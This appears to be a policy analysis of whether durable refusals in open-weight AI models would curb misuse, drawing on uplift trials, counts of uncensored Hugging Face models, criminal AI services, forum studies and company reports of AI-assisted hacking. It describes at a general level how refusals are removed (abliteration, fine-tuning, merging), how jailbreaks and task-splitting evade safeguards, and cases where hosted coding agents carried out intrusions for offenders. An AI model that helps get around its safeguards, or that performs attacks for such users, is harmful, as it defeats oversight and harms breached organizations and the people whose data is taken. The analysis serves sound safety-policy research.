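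The same refusal would prevent many more completions if newer models helped novices more. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that a future trial found success rates of 5 percent without AI and 25 percent with it. Denying that help to 1,000 novices would prevent 200 completions. In this scenario, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, little more than doubling although laboratory success rose fivefold. Their estimates covered all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, so novices using AI would account for only part of the total.

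Suppose instead that a lack of hands-on skill stops nearly all novices, however good the advice gets. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in Turner's *November 2026 links* (2026), write that biosecurity specialists should then focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse commercial or automated laboratories. Trained insiders already have the skill, so any gain from AI would add to a much higher p₀. Durable refusals would then matter mainly if they stopped these insiders.

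A model can't sensibly refuse some of this help. The clearest benefit in the Active Site trial was in growing human cells, which students and medical researchers do every day, and a model that refused to explain it would be useless to them for that work. A model can refuse to give advice about a particular pathogen, or about how to make one more dangerous, but the trial used a harmless virus and didn't measure how much that advice helps.

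The participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study used hosted models with their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6 percent of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. The questions came from standard tests, and many may never have triggered a refusal, so the figure doesn't show that nearly everyone defeated one. It still suggests that the safeguards of 2025 left most of this kind of help available, and making the refusals harder to remove would not have changed that.

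Late evidence is a particular problem for open-weight models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Righetti proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, so that companies could tighten safeguards if the results were worrying, but he notes that this works only when a company can reverse its release decision. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a trial that finds large gains comes too late. People may also get more out of the same weights over time, as they become better at using AI and others build tools around the model. A developer could reasonably add durable refusals before anyone has shown that novices benefit, provided the refusals make the model only slightly less useful.

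### Beyond biology

These results apply best to other harms that involve delicate physical work. Someone making a chemical weapon also has to handle materials and recognize when a step has gone wrong, so advice alone may not help a novice much. Active Site names chemical synthesis as a skill that future trials could cover, but the biology results don't measure it.

Hacking and fraud don't require laboratory work. A failed attempt to break into a computer usually shows up in seconds, whereas a failed cell culture can take days to notice and may leave no clue about the cause. The large gains in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study may therefore be a better guide to these crimes than the small gains in laboratory work. They are still only a rough guide, because participants answered biology questions and did not face a target who could defend a network or become suspicious of a message.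 For crimes that people already commit with AI, records of what offenders do are better evidence than a biology trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A refusal that forced someone doing similar technical work to switch to the older model would therefore delay them by about half a day, which probably wouldn't stop a criminal programmer.

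## Model hubs and criminal markets: how actors get models that do not refuse

Most people who use an uncensored model download a copy that someone else altered, or use a service that runs one. In mid-2026, Hugging Face listed one altered copy of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, with 437,000 downloads. Even if only one in a hundred of those downloads came from a different person, the copy reached more than 4,000 people, and only its maker needed to know how to remove refusals.

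*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, found that the top 5 percent of uploaders accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads. More than half of the models were in a file format suited to ordinary home computers. Making refusals harder to remove would therefore affect most users mainly through its effect on a small share of uploaders. Some of these uploaders may only repackage other people's work, but those who do alter models probably have more skill and practice than most, so they would be among the last to give up if removal became harder.

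### How many uncensored models there are

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most careful count of uncensored models so far. They couldn't test every model on Hugging Face, because it hosted more than 700,000 and each would have taken at least ten minutes to install. Instead, they used each model's origins to judge whether it was uncensored. A model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on toxic text is very likely uncensored too, even if its description doesn't say so.

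They gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets that people had used to train them. They then built a network that linked each model to the models and datasets it came from. For 2,436 models the makers' own descriptions settled the matter, and half of these were uncensored and half safety-trained. Lin and colleagues used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest from each model's description and those of its relatives. For a model v, the classifier computes

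h′_v = Σ α_vu · W · h_u

where the sum runs over v's relatives u in the network, h_u is a list of numbers summarizing u's description and origins, W is a learned set of weights, and α_vu is a learned measure of how relevant that relative is.

The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. It had matched known labels about 99 percent of the time, and when Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the uncensored models directly, they confirmed the label for all of them. Uncensored models answered 69 percent of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23 percent for safety-trained models. For requests about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* similarly reports that altered models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests and unmodified ones with 18.8 percent. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as readily as those with 70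 billion, so someone with modest hardware has to use a less capable model, but not necessarily one that refuses more often.

The total of 11,598 greatly overstates how often people remove refusals. About three quarters of the models are copies of other uncensored models, compressed to need less memory. Another 744 are merges, which blend the weights of several models. Training or fine-tuning produced 1,620, and 548 came from abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals, without further training. Leaving merges aside, Lin and colleagues found at most about 2,200 cases of somebody removing a model's refusals. The true number is lower, because some of those people started from a model that had no refusals to remove.

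The most downloaded model in the study, Mistral-7B-v0.1, never had refusals. The French company Mistral released it as a base model, meaning one with no post-training, and it has almost 20 million downloads. The ten most popular models include four other base models, GPT-J and three versions of GPT-Neo. Together these five account for about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the roughly 179 million that the study's average implies for all 11,598 models. Durable refusals could not have prevented any of those 50 million downloads, because the models had no refusals to remove.

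Downloads also don't measure misuse, since researchers and companies use base models to build their own products. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who loads a model onto a new rented machine every day adds one download each time. A website that downloads a model once and serves thousands of customers adds only one.

Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose makers advertised sexual or other adult role-play and 413 whose makers advertised offensive cybersecurity, which suggests that sex is a much bigger attraction than crime. Some of this role-play involves child sexual abuse, which is a serious harm. But many people who want an uncensored model intend nothing criminal, and their demand keeps uploaders producing these models. If a developer's model refused fewer harmless requests, fewer people might therefore have a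 reason to break its refusals.

### Why the counts differ

Two counts from 2026 are lower than the one by Lin and colleagues, although the supply has grown. In May, WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker's July count was somewhat higher.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models classified by descent, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
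| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, among them "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as having no safeguards | Over 6,500 |

The rows don't form a trend because each count used different rules for which models to include. A keyword search for "roleplay" includes models that may refuse many requests, and a search by tag misses altered models that their makers didn't tag.

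The trend is clearer within a single source. WYSU reports more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and says the process has recently become much more accessible. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. People published many more altered copies when removing refusals got easier, as the cost model would predict. But developers also released more and better models worth altering, so it is unknown how much of the growth came from easier methods. The growth is still some reason to think that making refusals harder to remove would slow the supply.

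### Services built on uncensored models

Many people use uncensored models through websites and never handle the model files. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on such models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, and its operators had renamed the models, apparently to hide where they came from. Lin and colleagues also found 229 free applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Most had harmless purposes, and none of the 14 they judged malicious was for hacking.

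Of the 32 relevant listings found on three underground forums, 20 promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the chatbots that criminals sell, so even someone who can't alter a model can learn to run one without paying.

Thirty-two is very small compared with the 16,106 listings the researchers collected. But they searched for the names of known uncensored models, so they would have missed any seller who kept the model's name secret. Sellers often do, because few customers would pay much for a model they knew they could download for free.

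### What criminals sell

According to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, a June 2026 survey of this market by the security company Rapid7, most sellers have not built their own model. Some run altered open-weight models. Others resell a commercial hosted model through a new interface, with added instructions that bypass its safeguards. There is also a trade in stolen accounts and API keys, the codes that let software use a hosted model at the account holder's expense.

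Entry-level access costs a few dozen dollars or less, while professional systems can cost thousands. Criminals at the low end of the market often default to free tools or stolen access to ordinary AI services. Many products are short-lived, and some are scams aimed at other criminals. The creator of WormGPT, an early and notorious product, shut it down in August 2023, and unrelated sellers have used the name since. How easily criminals can buy these products doesn't show whether the products are worth the money.

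Sophos's *Devil's advocate?* describes a newer service, Luciferus, that sells uncensored answers by subscription. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the seller advertised it on a hacking forum in August 2026 at $35 to $75 a month and charged less on the service's own website. The seller claimed to use a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos's researchers could not verify that and suspect, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. When they used the cheapest plan to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, the service complied with source code and an explanation. They didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show how good the code is.

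Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold for writing malware and phishing messages, ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026). Its sellers had promised a custom AI on their own servers. The part of the service that used those commercial products did not depend on removing refusals from an open-weight model, so making such refusals durable would not have stopped it.

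A seller who depends on a hosted model can lose the product suddenly if the provider closes the account or fixes the weakness that let requests through. Sophos's researchers expect services like Luciferus to last longer because the seller controls the model. But running a large model on rented chips costs more than using a stolen key, so both kinds of service are viable. Rapid7 doesn't estimate their relative sizes.

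### Suppliers who pay once and sell many times

An organized criminal group can treat the cost of removing a refusal as an investment. If removal costs R, and the altered model brings in n paying customers for T months at a monthly profit of m each, the group should pay for the removal when

n · T · m > R

Suppose a service charges $35 a month, the price of Luciferus's cheapest plan on the forum, and spends $10 of it on computing. Suppose its altered model also stays better than easily altered ones for six months. The $10 and the customer numbers below are guesses.

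| Paying customers | Highest removal cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| 100 | $15,000 |
| 500 | $75,000 |
| 5,000 | $750,000 |

If removing a model's refusals cost $50,000, an ordinary opportunist couldn't afford it, but a seller with 500 customers could pay that and still make a profit. Each customer's share would be about $17 a month, well within the opportunist's $2,000 budget in the earlier worked example. To deter sellers, removal would therefore have to cost more than the best-placed supplier expects to earn, which can be many times what any single customer could spend.

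These thresholds are probably too high for most real sellers. The calculation attributes every customer to the altered model, but a seller could attract many of them with an older model. If 400 of the 500 would have subscribed anyway, the altered model adds only 100 customers, and the most the seller should pay for it falls from $75,000 to $15,000.

Buyers also have trouble telling what they are getting. Luciferus's seller claims the model is proprietary, but it may well be Qwen, and copycats still use the name WormGPT. A seller who spent $50,000 unlocking a better model would struggle to prove it to customers, and a rival could make the same claim for free. Weak trust among criminals may therefore somewhat reduce the incentive to pay for removing durable refusals, at least where customers can't easily test the product. Hackers can check whether an exploit works, so they are harder to fool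 than people buying scam scripts.

Some sellers also offer to train a model for buyers who lack the skill to do it themselves. Luciferus's forum advertisement includes a private model trained on the buyer's own data, with dedicated computing power, at a negotiable price. If the offer is genuine, a fraud ring could get a custom model without recruiting a programmer, though it would have to trust the seller with its data and plans.

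Commercial suppliers of altered models are less likely to serve someone planning a biological attack. The services in these surveys sell help with fraud, hacking and sexual content. A supplier who makes a living from fraudsters would gain little from a customer interested in pathogens, and would risk a lot if that customer drew the attention of an intelligence agency. A lone microbiologist is more likely to depend on free altered copies made for other purposes. If refusals were so hard to remove that only commercial suppliers did it, the microbiologist might not get an altered copy, even though hackers could buy access to one.

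### How good the substitutes are

How much a refused user loses by switching models depends on how capable the remaining models are and how readily they comply. Government testers have measured both. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives an estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

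| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Field | Months behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had come closer by the summer of 2026. Barry's estimate doesn't clearly show a reversal, because Epoch AI uses its own index.

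A lag of a few months matters more for some tasks than others. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly, and three leading hosted models scored between 91 and 96 percent. On a test of turning browser flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, while the hosted models scored between 38 and 57 percent. Someone who wants scientific facts explained would lose little by switching to GLM-5.2, but a hacker working on difficult targets would lose a lot. CAISI ran the hosted models with their outer filters switched off, so a criminal using the public versions would get less from them than these scores suggest.

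CAISI also measured how often the unaltered GLM-5.2 refuses. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten long exploit-building tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. A user who words requests carefully may therefore not need to remove the model's refusals.

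CAISI didn't test copies with the refusals removed, and describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anthropic tested a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the copy complied with every harmful request and built a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12 percent of attempts. At that success rate, the model's lack of ability limits a hacker far more than refusals do.

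Weaker uncensored models can also be more useful in combination with stronger models than alone. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that used an uncensored model to write basic ransomware and then a more capable, safety-trained model to improve it. The request to the second model presumably looked like ordinary programming work. An opportunist who can split a task this way loses less by falling back on an old model than a comparison of the two models would suggest.

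### What durable refusals could change

If a developer gives its next model durable refusals, fewer people should be able to publish altered copies of it. New altered copies are the part of the supply that has grown fastest, and they matter most for difficult hacking, where each new model adds a good deal. The refusals would have to withstand abliteration and merging as well as fine-tuning, because uploaders already use all three. Lin and colleagues found that merging an uncensored model with another one produced a level of compliance between the two.

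The developer would also have to keep the base model private. If it published a base version alongside the refusing one, anybody could train the base version to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. That takes more work than abliteration, but making the refusing version more durable doesn't make it any harder. A policy that required durable refusals but ignored base models would leave this route open.

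Fine-tuning-resistant refusals in new models would not remove the uncensored models already in circulation. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face mostly acts only when users complain, and that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to at least one of five other hosting sites. 何 reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking, but other unrestricted models from the same uploader remained available. Older models can already handle fraud and phishing, so the existing copies will probably be good enough for those crimes for years.

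The stock of altered models also limits how much one developer can achieve. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 2026, about six weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 had come with durable refusals, an opportunist could instead have used an altered copy of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model until then.

Resold access to hosted models would also continue, since sellers get it through stolen keys, false accounts and cleverly worded requests. Providers can respond by monitoring who uses a model and restricting access, as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*. If durable refusals made good altered copies scarce, more sellers would probably turn to hosted models, and their customers would lose some privacy and reliability. Google could find out that Xanthorox ran on Gemini and act on it, but Alibaba has no comparable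 way to cut off Luciferus if that service does run on a copy of Qwen.

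## Forum and account records: what AI help has done for offenders of different skill

People who buy or download an uncensored model don't always benefit much from it. On public hacking forums, newcomers mostly complain that AI is of little use to them. But AI companies and police forces have recorded people with modest skills breaking into dozens of organizations with AI help. This difference matters because the objection to durable refusals assumes that people with little skill pose little risk.

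### What people say on criminal forums

The forum evidence comes mainly from Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026). They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it). They found 97,895 threads dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025.

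The researchers read about 3,200 of these discussions closely. Six hundred came from random samples, and an open-weight model selected the rest as likely to be about AI-assisted coding. About four in five of the model's selections were relevant, but it nearly always assigned them to the wrong category. Its selections also made AI coding look far more common than it was in the random samples. The findings therefore depend on the researchers' own reading. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

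Low-skill users gained little from AI coding tools. Someone who can't program doesn't know which part of a broken program to fix, or what to ask the model to change. When one user posted a method for using DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware, another replied that a security analyst facing such malware would be done in an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. People who could already program did save time, mostly on ordinary tasks that they would otherwise have looked up on the web.

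The forums are full of free or cheap ready-made attack scripts, which already served newcomers better than a model would. AI adds little for someone who has a working script, so refusing to write one prevents almost no harm.

Services sold as criminal AI disappointed too. Users asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described success with these tools. When they withdrew one much-publicized service, people claiming to be its developers said it was no more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. The service ran on GPT-J, a base model that never had refusals.

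AI made more difference to spam and fraud. Forum users used it to fill websites with generated articles for advertising money, run social media bots and run romance scams on more victims at once. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. A model has little basis for refusing a request for a blog post about dentists, so much of this activity would continue even if refusals were durable.

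For the 2026 update, Hughes and colleagues extended the collection to July 10, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. AI coding, especially with Claude, spread quickly through the forums from January. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A typical poster announced a finished AI-assisted program and then complained that nobody would pay for it. The researchers conclude that the tools worked well only for people who already had the skills.

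### Safeguards as an obstacle to newcomers

The forum study also contains some of the best evidence that refusals inconvenience real offenders. Early on, users easily found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks for the main hosted models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or a few days. By the second quarter of 2026, some methods were so elaborate that they involved switching between two companies' models partway through an answer.

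Many users turned to open models they could run offline, where known jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slower, needed substantial hardware and gave much worse answers. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally skeptical of claims about AI, consider this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for newcomers to use AI for crime at scale. They argue that even easily circumvented safeguards can add enough difficulty and delay to keep a scheme from growing.

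We can see why short-lived jailbreaks matter by working out how much of the time a user has one that works. If a jailbreak lasts L days and finding the next one takes S days, the share is

L / (L + S)

If a jailbreak lasts five days (L) and finding a replacement also takes five (S), the user has access half the time. If finding a replacement takes 20 days, the user has access a fifth of the time. Both values of S are invented because nobody has measured the search time. On an offline model L has no limit, so one good jailbreak gives permanent access, though the user still needs the hardware and gets poorer answers.

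Two cases involving sexual images also suggest that a refusal specialists can get around still keeps a great many other people from doing harm. In 2023 one forum user offered to turn photographs of women into nude images for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Customers presumably paid because they couldn't easily make the images themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see how well safeguards work. In early 2026, by contrast, the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualized images of real people for anyone who asked, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform.

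Forum users found the offline models a poor substitute for hosted ones, which is the most encouraging part of the forum evidence for durable refusals. Safeguards on hosted models work partly because the offline alternative is bad, and that alternative improves whenever a developer publishes a stronger open-weight model. If new open-weight models had refusals that people couldn't remove, newcomers would have to keep using older ones. Durable refusals could therefore help preserve the effect of hosted safeguards.

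But the study can't show that this would work, because none of the offline models had durable refusals. Users disliked those models for being slow and weak, and there is no record of how they would have reacted to a strong model that kept refusing. Forum posts are also better evidence of complaints than of people giving up. Some of those who complained may have carried on with a worse model or without one.

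Hosted models are harder to misuse partly because providers notice jailbreaks and block them, which nobody can do for published weights. If a refusal survives fine-tuning but fails against a certain prompt, the first person to post that prompt permanently defeats the refusal in every copy of the model. A refusal in an open-weight model would therefore need to resist both retraining and prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

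Hughes and colleagues also say that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers, some of whom have the time and skill to retrain models. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, summarizes his message to industry as "don't panic yet". He thinks the more immediate danger is companies and individuals adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill.

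### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic's records look more worrying. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

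The median user got help with 16 attack techniques in both halves of the year, but in the second half more people, including some with low or middling skill, used Claude inside networks they had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for the most serious activity of this kind, moving from one machine to another within a victim's network. Those accounts averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

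A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Guru and colleagues added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that working malware would be flagged even when it had no known victim. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a dangerous exploit could therefore score highly without intending harm. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

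Their result on skill bears most directly on the objection. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the risk score at only r = 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures followed a bell curve, the share of the less skilled half who scored above the median on everything else would be

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

which is about 41 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 14 percent. Among these accounts, then, knowing that someone had little skill said little about how concerning the rest of their activity was.

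The correlation is probably higher among all would-be offenders. Anthropic included only the investigated accounts that had enough detail to identify the attack techniques. A novice who made two clumsy requests and gave up would leave little to analyze, so the novices in the study are likely those who got unusually far. Very careful experts may have avoided detection altogether, and both omissions would make skill seem less important than it is.

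Skill is also hard to judge from how someone uses a model. An expert may write short, careless prompts because the agent doesn't need detail, and a novice can produce professional-looking code because the agent wrote it. Guru and colleagues based their scores on activity across Anthropic's products and on outside intelligence, but this evidence can't fully separate the user's ability from Claude's.

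### Lone hackers and criminal groups

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its main examples is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, news organizations and think tanks in spring 2026. Over about a month, this one person pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They also built a search engine for looking up people linked to the political movement they opposed, and published it on the dark web.

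The case clearly shows what one person can do with AI agents, but it is weaker evidence about unskilled people. The hacktivist wrote a custom scanner to find exposed API keys and, with Claude's help, developed an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. Anthropic doesn't establish how much of this the person could have done without AI. Someone who works alone isn't necessarily unskilled, and the report's comparison with earlier state operations is as much about how many people were needed as about how skilled they were.

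Its second main example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers left in by mistake. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In one attack, the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

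According to Anthropic, these operators often didn't understand the systems they were robbing. They gave the agent a general goal and let it work out where the valuable data was. Understanding an unfamiliar network used to take experience or time, so AI help probably added a lot. The operators still had advantages that a newcomer on a forum lacks, since they chose the targets, worked out how to make money from them, and had an established criminal brand to use in extortion.

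Anthropic says the cases in the report are its most notable and aren't typical of misuse. It also says the attackers mostly used familiar methods, and that the savings in labor mattered more than any new technique. Such savings make targets that yield little money worth attacking, even for an attacker who gains no new abilities.

These attackers used hosted models, which have refusals. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys when they found some. Making refusals in open-weight models more durable wouldn't have stopped either operation. The cases still show how much harm people could do with an open-weight model of similar ability if providers shut them out of hosted models.

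Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent cybercriminals who planned a mass attack together. Their script exploited an unknown flaw in a popular tool for administering computers. It let them skip the second step of a two-step login, though they still needed a valid username and password. Google says it may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit and alerting the tool's maker.

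Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a human criminal would have little reason to include. The flaw was also of a kind that models are good at spotting, whereas standard testing tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of input. The software's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose.

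Google doesn't believe the group used its own model, Gemini, and doesn't name another model, so we can't tell whether a durable refusal in an open-weight model could have delayed them. Defenders also search code for mistakes, so there may never have been grounds for a refusal.

### Attackers whom others call unskilled

Outside researchers have documented a clearer case of a low-skill attacker. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the security researchers OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where the attacker ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected passwords. The attacker got past most of the agents' safeguards.

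His lack of skill still limited him. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that he left traces of his identity, and that the researchers found no evidence he had made money from the stolen data. AI had helped him break in, but not stay hidden or sell what he took. The traces he left may help the police, but they don't undo the harm to the 14 companies.

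Amazon described a larger campaign in early 2026. According to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*, an actor of low to medium skill used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about a month. The attacks relied on weak security settings rather than advanced flaws. AI let the actor find and attack many badly protected devices, but this doesn't show that the actor could have broken into a well-protected one.

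A South Korean case shows how unreliable the label "unskilled" can be. In October 2026, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organizations over 13 months. 何 (2026) reports in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that the alleged leader had studied arts and sport, had no formal computing training and had learned to hack from YouTube and blogs. But he had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, which puts his experience well above that of most forum newcomers.

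The case allows an unusually direct comparison of one group before and after it adopted AI agents. At the end of August 2026, the alleged leader began using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that carries out simulated break-ins by itself. He then got into 60 companies in 44 days. That leaves about 30 organizations for the preceding year, so the rate rose roughly sixteenfold. The police said an attack on this scale used to require a whole hacking organization. Some of the increase could have other causes, such as a switch to easier targets, and the case has not yet gone through the courts.

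The group demanded modest sums. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), it sought a combined 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organizations, or roughly $7,000 each, and may have received less. The ransom figure also leaves out harm that may come to the people whose records the group took, including children enrolled at private academies.

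Age, like formal education, is a poor guide to an offender's skill. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that a teenager in Japan allegedly developed attack software with ChatGPT and used it to delete accounts at a video service. A 15-year-old has little money but may have been programming for years.

### Why the records disagree

The records disagree mostly because they include different people. Suppose that 10,000 newcomers try to hack with AI and 1 percent succeed in a serious attack. A researcher who reads 300 of their forum threads at random will find only about three successes, even if the successful people post as often as everyone else. A company that investigates serious misuse will mostly see the 100 who succeeded. Forums are therefore better evidence of what usually happens when a newcomer uses AI, while company records are better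 evidence of the worst results. We can't get the real success rate from either source.

The forum data also leaves out serious groups. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone could join, and they say their data gives no insight into closed or invitation-only groups. The criminals in Google's report were planning a mass attack using an unknown flaw, so they had good reason not to discuss it in public. The forum study found no credible account of offenders using AI to find new flaws, but the group in Google's report probably did.

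Successful newcomers may keep quiet too. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving offenders large new abilities, someone would be selling tools or lessons based on them, as forum users normally do. This is a good argument about methods that need special software or know-how, but it is less convincing about agents that anyone can rent and instruct in plain language, because there may be nothing left to sell. The researchers themselves noticed that no trade developed in bots that browse online marketplaces, because mainstream companies' agents could already do most of the work.

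Timing explains some of the difference. Most of the forum threads date from when people mainly used chatbots, which left the user to run the code and deal with the errors. Agents run the code and fix many of the errors, so the skill that forum users said they lacked matters less. The Korean group adopted its agents seven weeks after the forum data ends. However, agents were already available in the first half of 2026, and newcomers on the forums were still struggling then. A later round of the forum study could test whether newcomers have since caught up.

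The sources also differ in what counts as success. Forum users mostly wanted money and judged AI by whether it helped them make it. The hacktivist wanted to expose political opponents, and the man who breached 14 companies apparently earned nothing from the breaches. AI can therefore earn many criminals less than they hoped and still increase the damage they do.

Company records also have weaknesses. Anthropic scores its own data. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies and security firms generally don't publish the data behind their reports, and that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because a report on misuse advertises its investigators but also shows that its product helped criminals.

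Both records largely miss people who privately run open-weight models. This is the most important gap because durable refusals would mainly affect these people, while we know most about offenders who use hosted models. Anthropic can't see what people do with models they run privately, and a careful offender has little reason to describe it on a public forum. An offender who chose an uncensored model to avoid monitoring would appear only if the police seized the computer or researchers found the server, as OALABS did in its case.

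### Whether low skill still means low risk

In hacking, low skill is no longer a reliable sign of low risk. The forum study gives good reason to think that most low-skill users still achieve little, so the objection is right about the typical newcomer. But it is wrong about some of the people who matter most. The man who breached 14 companies shows that exceptions exist, and the firewall campaign suggests that they can be large.

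Hacking is where we would expect the rule to break down first, because a failed attempt costs so little. If an attacker tries n targets and has a chance s of breaking into each, the expected number of break-ins is

n · s

Suppose a novice working by hand tries ten targets with a 5 percent chance of breaking into each, which gives 0.5 expected break-ins. With an agent, the novice tries 500 targets. Even if the agent's careless attacks succeed only 3 percent of the time, the expected number rises to 15, which is 30 times as many. These numbers are invented, but the firewall campaign followed this pattern of many attempts against weak targets.

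This reasoning doesn't apply to biology, where each attempt takes materials and weeks of work. It also doesn't show that novices can match experts against well-defended targets, where s may be close to zero however many times the agent tries. Low-skill attackers are now most dangerous to small organizations with poor security, such as the private academies in the Korean case.

Refusals may not stop the people the rule misjudges. An agent that tests a company's defenses does nearly the same work whether or not the company agreed to the test. Anthropic found criminals using PentAGI, a publicly available framework for automated attacks, and Artex does a job that companies normally hire experts to do. A model that refused all such work would be useless to defenders, and one that allows it has to rely on what the user says about who owns the target.

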